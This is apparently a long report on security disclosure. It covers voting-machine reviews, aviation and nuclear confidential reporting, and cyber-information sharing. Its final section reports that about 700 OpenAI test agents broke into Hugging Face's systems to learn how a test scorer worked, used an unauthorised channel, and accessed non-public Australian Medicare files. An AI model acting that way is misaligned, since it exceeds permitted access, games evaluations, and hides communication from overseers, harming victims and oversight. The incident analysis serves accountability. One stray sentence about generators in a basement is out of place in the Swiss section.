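In elections, the losing side must be able to check the result, a demand that goes beyond safety and security. Airline passengers have no reason to suspect that an aviation regulator wants a crash. But the officials who approve and run voting machines work for a government whose party may be on the ballot, so a losing candidate may not accept their word. The loser may also suspect the manufacturer's programmers, who know the machine better than anyone.

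### Code on an open server

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. In early 2003 the source code for touch-screen voting machines made by Diebold, a large American supplier, turned up on a company server open to anyone on the internet. The Register's *Fraud potential found in e-voting systems* (2003) reported that four computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities had examined a copy.

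Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues published a first version of their findings that July. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004), they reported that a voter could cast any number of votes without the machine's software detecting it, and that a poll worker could alter votes. They judged the system "far below even the most minimal security standards" that apply elsewhere. They also argued that an outsider could have discovered the worst of these attacks without the source code.

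Diebold replied that the researchers had studied an old version and had ignored the procedures that poll workers follow. The first objection was hard to test, because outsiders could study only the version that had leaked. The second had some merit, because if one person votes ten times, the machine will report more votes than there are names in the polling station's register. But comparing the number of votes with the number of names cannot detect a program that moves votes from one candidate to another. Other researchers later obtained a real machine and built working versions of several of the attacks.

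Diebold's voting machines had passed official testing, but the testing laboratories had never examined certain scripts thoroughly. This was one reason California asked Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop to review part of Diebold's code. They reported the review in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (2006).

### California's confidential annexes

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to review voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. She gave the reviewers the complete source code. To justify this, the California Secretary of State (2007) quoted a federal advisory committee that wanted open-ended searches for vulnerabilities, including those that a maker's employees could exploit.

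One group of reviewers attacked the machines and another read the code. Critics called the attacks unrealistic until the code reviews came out a few days later. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier quoted Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia code review, as writing that the attackers had succeeded because the built-in protections "simply don't work properly". Matt Bishop, another reviewer, complained mainly that the teams had too little time, about two months.

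The reviewers publicly described what an attacker could achieve and put the details needed for an attack into confidential annexes. ES&S, another voting machine maker, had told the state that it accepted public findings but expected the reports to leave out whatever was "proprietary and confidential". However, details should go into an annex only if they would help an attacker, and a trade secret may be useless for that purpose.

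The public findings were detailed enough to act on. In August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval of the systems and allowed further use only under new conditions. If a machine crashed, for example, officials had to take it out of service and check all its votes by hand, according to the civil liberties group EFF. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008) took part in the California review and in a similar study in Ohio that December, which recommended that the state decertify its systems too.

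California was less careful about explaining what else it withheld. Gideon (2007) complained in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* that the reviews of the systems' documents were still unreleased in September and that Bowen's press office could not say when they would appear.

Georgia kept using the same Diebold models until the end of 2019 without repairing the flaws. Nobody is known to have used California's reports to attack them. This is weak evidence that publication was harmless, because the machines produced no paper ballots and a successful attack might have gone undetected.

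### The sealed report on Georgia's machines

Georgia replaced the Diebold machines in 2020 under a federal judge's order, choosing ballot-marking devices from Dominion Voting Systems. The voter selects candidates on a touch screen, and the device prints a ballot with the choices in words and in a QR code. A separate scanner counts the ballot by reading only the QR code. Voters who had sued over the old machines also challenged the new ones, and in September 2020 the judge, Amy Totenberg, let their experts test one under a confidentiality order.

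The experts were J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University. In about 12 person-weeks, they found flaws in almost every part of the device that an attacker could reach. The most serious, according to Halderman (2023), would let someone who had broken into a county's central election computer spread malicious software to every ballot-marking device in the county. The device had repeatedly passed tests by federally accredited laboratories.

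Halderman and Springall filed their report under seal on 1 July 2021. Georgia's lawyers received it at once. Dominion, the only company that could correct the software, did not receive it until December, and CISA did not receive it until February 2022. On 3 June 2022, CISA published *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, which lists nine flaws in general terms and recommends precautions. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. The court released the full report, with a few narrow redactions, on 14 June 2023.

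In January 2021, the election director of Coffee County, Georgia, let outsiders into the county's election office, and they already had the voting machine software when the experts made their filing.

Skoglund (2022), an expert witness in the case, found that they had taken complete copies of the software from the central server, a scanner and the ballot-marking devices. At least ten people connected with seven or more organisations had received copies by June.

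From then on, the seal protected only the analysis. People with a stolen copy could already search it for flaws and test attacks on it. A team of four as skilled as Halderman and Springall might have repeated their work in three weeks, while the seal lasted almost two years. Less skilled people might never have found the worst flaw without directions, so the seal gave some protection against them. But the narrow redactions of 2023 also withheld key technical details, while leaving the rest of the report readable.

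The seal also affected 16 other states, parts of which used the same device. Their officials heard nothing official until CISA's advisory, which Halderman thought was too vague to show them why the precautions were urgent.

Secrecy also made the political argument worse. According to the journalist Jessica Huseman, a summary of the findings had been public since August 2021, so people could argue about a report they could not read. Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger called it a "secret report" by a paid opponent of electronic voting and demanded its release. Totenberg refused to release it until she had seen the proposed redactions.

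Dominion hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to respond. MITRE called the attacks "operationally infeasible", but it had no access to the equipment and assumed that officials strictly controlled who could reach it. The Coffee County breach showed that this assumption was wrong. The court released both reports on the same day, and the two sides still disagreed about what they showed (Starks, 2023, *Court unseals long-awaited election security reports*).

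Publication did not lead to a quick fix. The US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, approved Dominion's corrected software in March 2023, but Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election.

### The German rule

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically. A national laboratory had examined samples, but the interior ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

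After two voters challenged the election, the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court was concerned that a single fault in a program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas someone who wants to falsify many paper ballots has to work hard and risks discovery.

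The judges did not accept official testing as a substitute, because citizens would still have to trust the officials. They took much the same view of publishing the source code, because only specialists can evaluate it, and they would do so long before anyone voted. The court would allow a machine that also produces a paper record the voter can check. According to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009), the court let the 2005 result stand because nobody had shown that the machines made errors.

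No citizen can watch an entire national paper count, but supporters of every party can each watch one polling station, and anyone can add up the published totals. Together they can catch fraud without any one of them understanding the whole process.

### The Swiss proof that proved nothing

Switzerland allows some citizens to vote over the internet, which leaves no paper ballot to recount. Swiss Post's new system was supposed to produce a mathematical proof that it had counted the votes correctly, and anyone could check the proof with their own software. Since 2017 the government had required providers of such systems to publish their source code.

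Swiss Post published its code on 7 February 2019, after the code passed certification, according to IPC's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019). Researchers had to accept conditions to get it. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague thought them too restrictive and downloaded an unofficial copy instead. Lewis (2019) explained in a talk that the three had signed no confidentiality agreement and had told Swiss Post about their findings as a courtesy.

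They found the flaw in the part of the system that keeps votes secret. Votes arrive encrypted, and several servers in turn shuffle them and encrypt them again, so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server must then prove that the votes it passed on are the ones it received, without revealing how it shuffled them. To do this, it first commits to certain numbers, which is like sealing them in an envelope so that the server cannot change them later.

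*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that whoever ran a server could keep a secret that let them swap the contents of the envelope. A dishonest operator could then replace votes and produce a proof that passed every check. One version of the attack required information from voters' computers. The other did not, but it worked only for certain candidates. The remedy was to generate the numbers used for the envelopes by a public procedure that prevents anyone from keeping such a secret.

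Scytl had a formal proof that the software it wrote was secure. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it assumed that the shuffling step was sound. The calculation for the two generators in one basement had the same weakness of depending on an untested assumption.

The researchers published on 12 March, 33 days after Swiss Post released the code. Two others, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, had found the same flaw independently. Swiss Post pointed out that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system, but the proof was meant to protect against the people running the servers as well as outside hackers.

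Later that month researchers reported a second flaw, which also affected the older system that four cantons were using. Swiss Post withdrew that system from the May vote, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019). The Chancellery had no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. Openness in Switzerland also helped voters in New South Wales, Australia, which used Scytl software and installed an emergency patch during an election, according to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*.

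The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting (VEleS)* (2022), which took effect in July 2022, requires cantons to ensure that the source code is published, along with descriptions of known flaws and evidence that the running programs came from the published code. It exempts widely used third-party components, as well as documents that an authority may withhold under freedom of information or data protection law. Anyone may download the code for free without registering, and may publish what they find.

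The owner may ask researchers to report flaws immediately and wait before publishing. But the Swiss Federal Chancellery's rules let the owner take legal action only against someone who has used the code commercially or in a working system. Researchers who decline to wait no longer risk a lawsuit from the owner for breaking its conditions.

Swiss Post now invites outsiders to attack its e-voting system every year. In 2026, participants reported six flaws and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). None of the flaws was critical and one was high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

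### The makers' case for secrecy

Voting machine makers have argued that publishing their source code would help attackers and competitors. The concern about attackers is strongest when the code would reveal details of an unrepaired flaw shortly before an election. A state cannot postpone an election as easily as an airline can ground an aircraft, and corrected software has to pass certification before officials can install it. Dominion's update spent about five months in federal testing.

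The argument for secrecy is weaker for the code as a whole, because makers have not managed to keep it secret. Diebold exposed its code on its own server. Officials in Georgia let outsiders copy Dominion's, and similar breaches occurred in Michigan and Colorado. Machines also spend years in local storerooms, where someone could copy the code. Dominion's design therefore failed Kerckhoffs's test, which requires a system to remain secure even if its design falls into an opponent's hands.

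A company that has paid to develop software has reason to worry about competitors. The Swiss rules address this by letting the owner sue anyone who uses the code commercially, while allowing everyone else to read it.

In 2003 Diebold used copyright notices to get internal emails about problems with its voting machines removed from the web. A federal court ruled the following year that the company had misused copyright law, because it knew that publishing some of the emails was lawful.

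Publishing source code does not guarantee that the code is good, and the Swiss system had passed certification with a serious flaw. But publication exposed that flaw before anyone voted on the new system, while Georgia's voters used the Diebold machines for more than 15 years. The Swiss test attracted over 3,000 participants, but a small county's software might attract no readers even if its maker published all of it.

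### Software independence

In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards institute NIST, proposed a way to make elections depend less on secrecy or perfect code. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Diebold's paperless machines did not meet this definition, but a scanner that counts hand-marked ballots can, because people can recount the paper without the scanner.

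Officials do not need to recount every ballot. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. Suppose a scanner reports that Alice beat Bob 60% to 40%. Officials start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.2 for each Alice ballot they draw and by 0.8 for each Bob ballot, and stop when the number reaches 20. If the scanner is right, this takes about 150 ballots on average.

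If the two candidates had actually tied, half the draws would multiply the number by 1.2 and half by 0.8. These average 1, so the number would not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20. The chance is smaller still if Bob won. If the number does not reach 20, officials keep drawing and eventually count every ballot by hand. Close contests require drawing many more ballots, about 60,000 on average when the margin is one percentage point.

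Officials can publish every part of this procedure in advance except which ballots they will draw, and they can choose those by rolling dice in public after the scanners have produced their totals. Even an attacker who has read all the scanner's code cannot know in advance which ballots officials will draw, and so cannot limit the tampering to the others.

The audit is reliable only if the paper records voters' choices correctly. If malicious software on a Georgia device changed the QR code but not the printed names, an audit of the names could reveal it. If it changed both, the audit would confirm the wrong result, and only voters who read their ballots could notice. In a mock election that Halderman ran with his students, about 6% of voters reported the errors the team had planted.

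Suppose a million people vote and the true winner leads by 5,000. If 6% of affected voters notice the error and get a new ballot, an attacker has to alter about 2,700 ballots to reverse the result. About 160 people will complain, or roughly one for every three polling places if there are 500. Officials could not tell whether these voters had found an attack or pressed the wrong button. Even if officials believed the voters, they could not work out the correct result from the paper. Rivest and Wack therefore defined a stronger version of software independence, in which officials can correct an error without repeating the election. Hand-marked ballots can meet this standard if officials store them safely.

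A related problem arose in Switzerland on 8 March 2026, when the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 internet votes. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* reported that three USB sticks failed to open the electronic ballot box, although officials had the correct code. The canton said Swiss Post's system was not at fault. It was immediately clear that the votes were missing, but there were no paper ballots to count instead.

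The Federal Chancellery said that the uncounted votes could not have changed the results but that the canton had violated the affected voters' political rights, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026). Basel suspended its trial until the end of the year, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The authorities suspected that the problem lay in how people had handled the sticks. If so, reading the source code would probably not have prevented the failure.

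### Certification and access since 2021

US federal guidelines have required software independence since 2021. The guidelines are voluntary unless a state makes them compulsory, and the EAC did not certify a system under them until 2025, when it approved one made by Hart InterCivic. Certification under the older rules had not required makers to fix the flaws Halderman found. According to him, the EAC said that none of them violated the applicable requirements. The EAC (2022) did support coordinated disclosure by makers and said it would try to set up its own programme.

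A few American towns and counties have bought voting machines whose source code is public. VotingWorks, a non-profit, publishes the software for its scanners and ballot-marking devices, which local governments in Mississippi and New Hampshire have used. Voters there still need paper ballots and audits because they cannot see whether a machine is running the published software.

The Georgia lawsuit ended in 2025, when Totenberg ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. She did not decide whether the state's voting system was constitutional. The legislature had already voted in 2024 for a ban on counting votes by QR code, effective July 2026.

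Disputes over who may inspect voting machines have continued. In 2025 a Justice Department official asked two Missouri county clerks for access to machines used in the 2020 election, and both refused. The clerks had reason to be cautious after the copying of software in Coffee County, where the people responsible were looking for evidence that Donald Trump had won that election. Georgia had counted all of its roughly five million presidential ballots by hand in November 2020 and confirmed that he had lost the state. The hand count would have exposed an attack that changed only the QR codes, but it relied on printed names that few voters had checked.

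## Confidential reporting and closed sharing groups

People often dare not publish a warning that would help others. A pilot who nearly hit a mountain may fear losing his licence, and a bank that has found an intruder may not want the intruder to know. A confidential reporting scheme solves the pilot's problem by publishing the lesson but hiding who reported it. The bank can instead use a closed sharing group, which limits who may read the warning.

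### The warning that did not reach TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, crosswinds forced TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, to divert to Dulles. After the controller cleared the crew for the approach, they descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to *Secret is safe*, an article by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

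The accident report, republished by the FAA (2022), found that the crew expected the controller to clear them for the approach only once they were past all obstructions. The side view on their chart also left out some minimum altitudes that appeared on the map view. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on one segment but decided it did not apply because the aircraft was not on that segment.

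Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it to United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned its other pilots. NASA's accounts differ on whether anyone outside United was told. The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as shared only within the company, while *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) reports that the FAA was notified. Linda Connell, who later ran the national reporting system, told AOPA that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". In any case, nobody had an established way to pass the warning to TWA's pilots.

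### Why pilots report to NASA

In May 1975 the FAA opened a reporting programme, but after six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA. The FAA could fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the Air Line Pilots Association insisted that it could not also collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes. The union suggested NASA, the US space agency, which studied human error in flight and had no power to punish anyone. The FAA agreed to pay for the scheme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of its work.

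The increase from no reports to 1,464 is unusually direct evidence that people care who receives a report. But NASA's independence may not explain the whole increase, because the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, had also insisted on strong protection from penalties.

NASA's report form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can correct it, such as the FAA or an airport. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for full study. They may telephone the reporter with questions, which they could not do if the reports were anonymous. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes other identifying details, often replacing the airport's name with "ZZZ", adds the record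 to a public database and destroys the original.

The FAA may still find that a pilot who filed a report broke a rule. But it will not fine him or suspend his licence if the violation was inadvertent, he had committed no other in the previous five years, and he reported it to NASA within 10 days. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or violations that show a lack of competence, which are the cases where the public has most reason to hold someone responsible. The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and NASA may not tell it.

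By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now receives about 10,000 reports a month, up from 400 in its early days. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is probably true, because a pilot whose identity was revealed would have good reason to complain.

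Some alerts help people outside aviation correct a hazard. When pilots complained that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them, NASA's alert also reached the state energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors.

The reports are less useful as statistics. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, warns that the reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. An increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots have learned to use the form. Controllers sent only 3% of the reports in February 2026, but this does not show that they make few mistakes.

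Most reports never appear in the public database; AOPA put the published share at about 7%. The newsroom InvestigateWest had earlier reported that NASA fully processed only 20% of reports, and quoted Connell as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997.

After September 2001, the system also began to receive reports of security incidents. Connell wrote in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that these were extremely sensitive and needed different handling. Removing a mechanic's name from a report about an unguarded gate protects the mechanic, but an attacker could still learn about the gate from the report. NASA therefore proposed a separate Security Incident Reporting System with more extensive protections. In 2005, Nextgov's *Hi-Tec deploys aviation-security complaint system* reported that a contractor was helping to deploy it and that the Transportation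 Security Administration used the information to strengthen its procedures.

### Information Sharing and Analysis Centers

A public report of a cyberattack, like one of an unguarded gate, can help other attackers, so most industries limit who sees such reports. In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to set up a centre to share information about attacks. The directive suggested modelling it partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Industries instead created separate Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Banks opened the first in 1999, and more than twenty now exist, including the carmakers' Auto-ISAC.

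Most ISACs admit only organisations in their own industry and charge them a fee, which often depends on the organisation's size. Members exchange the internet addresses that attackers use, signatures of malicious files, examples of fraudulent emails, newly found vulnerabilities and advice on protection. An ISAC can also remove the victim's name before sending a warning, which combines confidential reporting with a closed sharing group.

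The electricity industry's ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also enforces the power grid's security rules. This created the same problem that made the FAA's programme fail, so the corporation keeps the ISAC separate from its enforcement staff to let companies report break-ins without risking a fine.

Members use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to tell recipients how far a message may travel. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyberattacks, published the current version, TLP 2.0, in August 2022. It has five labels:

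- **TLP:RED:** only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER:** people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients.
- **TLP:GREEN:** the recipient's wider community, such as other companies in the industry, but not through public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR:** anyone.

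Suppose a water company discovers that an intruder has reached its pump controllers through a maintenance connection that still had its factory password. Its ISAC could send members a TLP:AMBER warning with the make of the equipment and the addresses the intruder used. On the same day, it could publish a TLP:CLEAR notice advising every water company to change factory passwords and check who has logged in. The public notice would leave out the addresses, because the intruder would stop using them once they were published and members could no longer detect the intruder by looking for them. The notice would still give small companies outside the ISAC the most useful advice.

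The labels have no legal force of their own. A member who forwards an AMBER message to a journalist risks expulsion and losing other members' trust, but normally breaks a law only if another rule or contract protects the information.

### The legal shield and its expiry dates

Company lawyers may object to sharing because exchanging information with competitors could raise antitrust questions, and documents given to the government could become public under freedom of information law. Congress addressed these concerns in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of an attack with one another or the government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts the shared information from freedom of information requests and preserves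 the company's legal privileges, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

This legal protection is narrower than the one for pilots. The FAA waives the penalty for the pilot's mistake, while the 2015 Act protects companies only from liability for sharing information. Customers can still sue a company for failing to prevent the attack.

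The Act was due to last ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and let it lapse again at the end of January. On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed a renewal retroactive to the first expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026.

Longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has instead put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that some lawmakers feared disputes over the war with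 Iran and the size of the defence budget would make that bill fail for the first time in decades.

The lapses offer some evidence of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is only his impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the protection retroactively, as it did. The lapses therefore do not show what would happen if the Act ended permanently.

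Industry associations are more worried about new schemes. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that they told House leaders the Treasury's "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse would be at risk without the Act. Companies and agencies work together in the clearinghouse to find and fix vulnerabilities. The associations were lobbying for renewal, but a company deciding whether to join a new scheme does have more reason to wait than one that has shared information for ten years.

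### What members contribute and who is left out

Legal protection removes one risk of sharing information about attacks, but it gives companies little reason to share. Suppose an ISAC has 100 members, and a company that suffers an attack spends $10,000 preparing a warning that saves each of the others $1,000. The warning saves the other members $99,000 in total, but saves nothing for the company that wrote it. If each member suffers one attack a year and reports it, every member spends $10,000 and saves $99,000. A member who reads the warnings but never writes one saves the same $99,000 and spends nothing. The economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analysed this incentive in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) and concluded that companies will tend to free-ride unless they are rewarded for contributing.

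The government's own exchange seems to have had this problem. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated feed of attack indicators under the 2015 Act. In mid-2018 more than 200 organisations, including federal agencies, were receiving the feed, but only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to it. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The feed could deliver an indicator within minutes, but the inspector general also found that entries often lacked the background recipients needed to act on them.

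Some groups require members to contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, sets a minimum amount of information that each must share. ISACs seldom do this, since a small company may detect few attacks and so have little to offer. NASA publishes monthly counts of the reports and alerts in its scheme. ISACs do not usually publish comparable figures, so outsiders can follow them much less closely, and it is hard to say how many members only read what others share.

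Small organisations may also be unable to afford membership or have nobody to read the warnings. State and local governments could join their ISAC for free until federal funding ended on 30 September 2025 and the centre began charging for membership. Towns that leave to save money may be the ones that most need help.

Sharing groups limited to one industry can exclude others who need the information. Dragos warned the electricity industry's group about the Triton malware before publishing anything, though the victim was a petrochemical plant and similar plants used the same controllers. Independent researchers usually cannot join either, so they may spend months on a flaw that members already know about. Customers and neighbours learn only what members choose to publish.

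Airlines have a similar problem with their own confidential schemes, in which pilots report to the company and receive limited immunity. The NASA paper on confidential reporting warned that a company might suppress reports that made it look bad, so other airlines would not learn from them. United's warning had likewise stayed within the company in 1974. Most airlines with such schemes now support sharing their reports with NASA.

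### Peer reviews of nuclear plants

The nuclear industry learned the same lesson in 1979. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the reactor's condition and reduced its emergency cooling, but corrected the mistake in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, urged the company to warn other plants, but the company did not. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with the same kind of reactor, and about half the core melted.

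American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It collects reports of problems from every plant and distributes the lessons. It also sends a team, which includes staff from other plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, compares what they do with best practice elsewhere, and gives its findings to the plant's managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5, and its president presents the results to the industry's chief executives in private. The industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

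After Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989 to do similar work internationally. WANO does not publish its reviews. It has members in countries whose governments distrust one another, and some might not admit a foreign team that published its findings.

Free riding is less of a problem among nuclear plant operators than among companies facing cyberattacks. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. A well-run operator therefore gains from helping the worst one improve. A bank has a weaker reason to help a rival, since customers who leave the rival after a cyberattack may switch to that bank.

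Private pressure sometimes fails. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but nearby residents had no access to these warnings. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management so harshly that its top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted in public.

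WANO's reviews did not prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011. They had concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to its design or its preparations for a severe accident. WANO later added these subjects and made its reviews more frequent. Outside engineers might have noticed the omission sooner if they could have read the reports.

### Would candour survive publication?

Closed groups defend their secrecy by arguing that people would stop being frank if outsiders could read what they wrote. An American appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, had asked the NRC for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. The court allowed the NRC to refuse, reasoning that companies would stop volunteering information if the government released what they normally kept private.

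The aviation scheme shows that publishing lessons need not discourage reporting. NASA has published extracts from reports in its newsletter since 1979 and opened its online database in 2006. Connell put the intake at about 38,000 reports a year in the early 2000s, and in 2023 it was 106,087. Electronic forms and reports passed on by airlines probably account for much of the increase, but the number should have fallen if the database had frightened pilots away from reporting.

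Pilots also report for reasons other than escaping punishment. AOPA wrote that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with a broken rule. Those reporters gain no immunity, but they accept that the public may read an edited version of their account.

The comparison has limits. NASA chooses what to publish and destroys the originals, so aviation does not show that people would stay candid if every report were released in full. Nuclear plants are also harder to anonymise than pilots, because the United States has fewer than 60 plant sites and a description of an unusual pump may identify one of them even without its name. INPO's reviews also contain blunt opinions about managers, which reviewers might soften if newspapers could print them.

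Nuclear operators nevertheless report many serious events publicly under their own names. US rules require a plant to report such an event to the NRC within 60 days, including its cause and the planned correction. The NRC then publishes the report with any sensitive details removed. INPO, by contrast, relies on plants to volunteer judgements that regulation could not easily compel.

The argument from candour therefore supports hiding a reporter's name, and perhaps a reviewer's opinion of a manager, but gives little reason to hide the technical lesson. A reviewer who finds that operators at several plants misread the same gauge can publish that finding without naming any of them.

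## AI incidents: who is told, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face treated the break-in as an attack, but for OpenAI it was an accident, because nobody there had told the agents to attack anyone. Nuclear plants and pacemaker manufacturers must by law report serious accidents, but no American rule on AI incidents required OpenAI to report this one.

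### Six weeks of disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had closed the flaws, informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, but it did not know which AI model was involved or who was running it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

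According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company discovered the next day that its own agents were responsible for the incident. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

Most of the delay came before the alert. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the channel or did not see what it meant, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. At Petro Rabigh, too, different people had different clues to the same attack.

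OpenAI (2026) followed the usual rules of coordinated disclosure for the software flaws its agents had found. On 21 July it wrote that it had reported a flaw to the maker of an unnamed product. OpenAI named the product a week later, and the maker confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. OpenAI had no comparable routine for explaining what the agents had done. According to Fortune (2026), executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for details, and on 24 July it promised a technical report but gave no date.

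At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier notice (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI disclosed in the update that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. It did not name the services but promised to tell their owners directly.

Two fuller reports came out on 26 August, a 37-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one written jointly by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included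 the models' written reasoning. OpenAI could redact the joint report, but the researchers stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's report did not give the number, though the company confirmed it, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In July OpenAI had written that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. But METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers, and mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI gave a similar explanation the same day, five weeks after its first notice.

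Mission Local reported that the researchers had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI took appropriate action on what it knew and when. OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early warning signs. Forlini noted that it also left out the specific instructions it had given the agents. An attacker might learn something from the code in Hugging Face's report, but most of the missing information, such as who at OpenAI read which warning in May, would be of little use to one.

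### Months before the victims heard

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases. In August it found that one of its agents had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and reached non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

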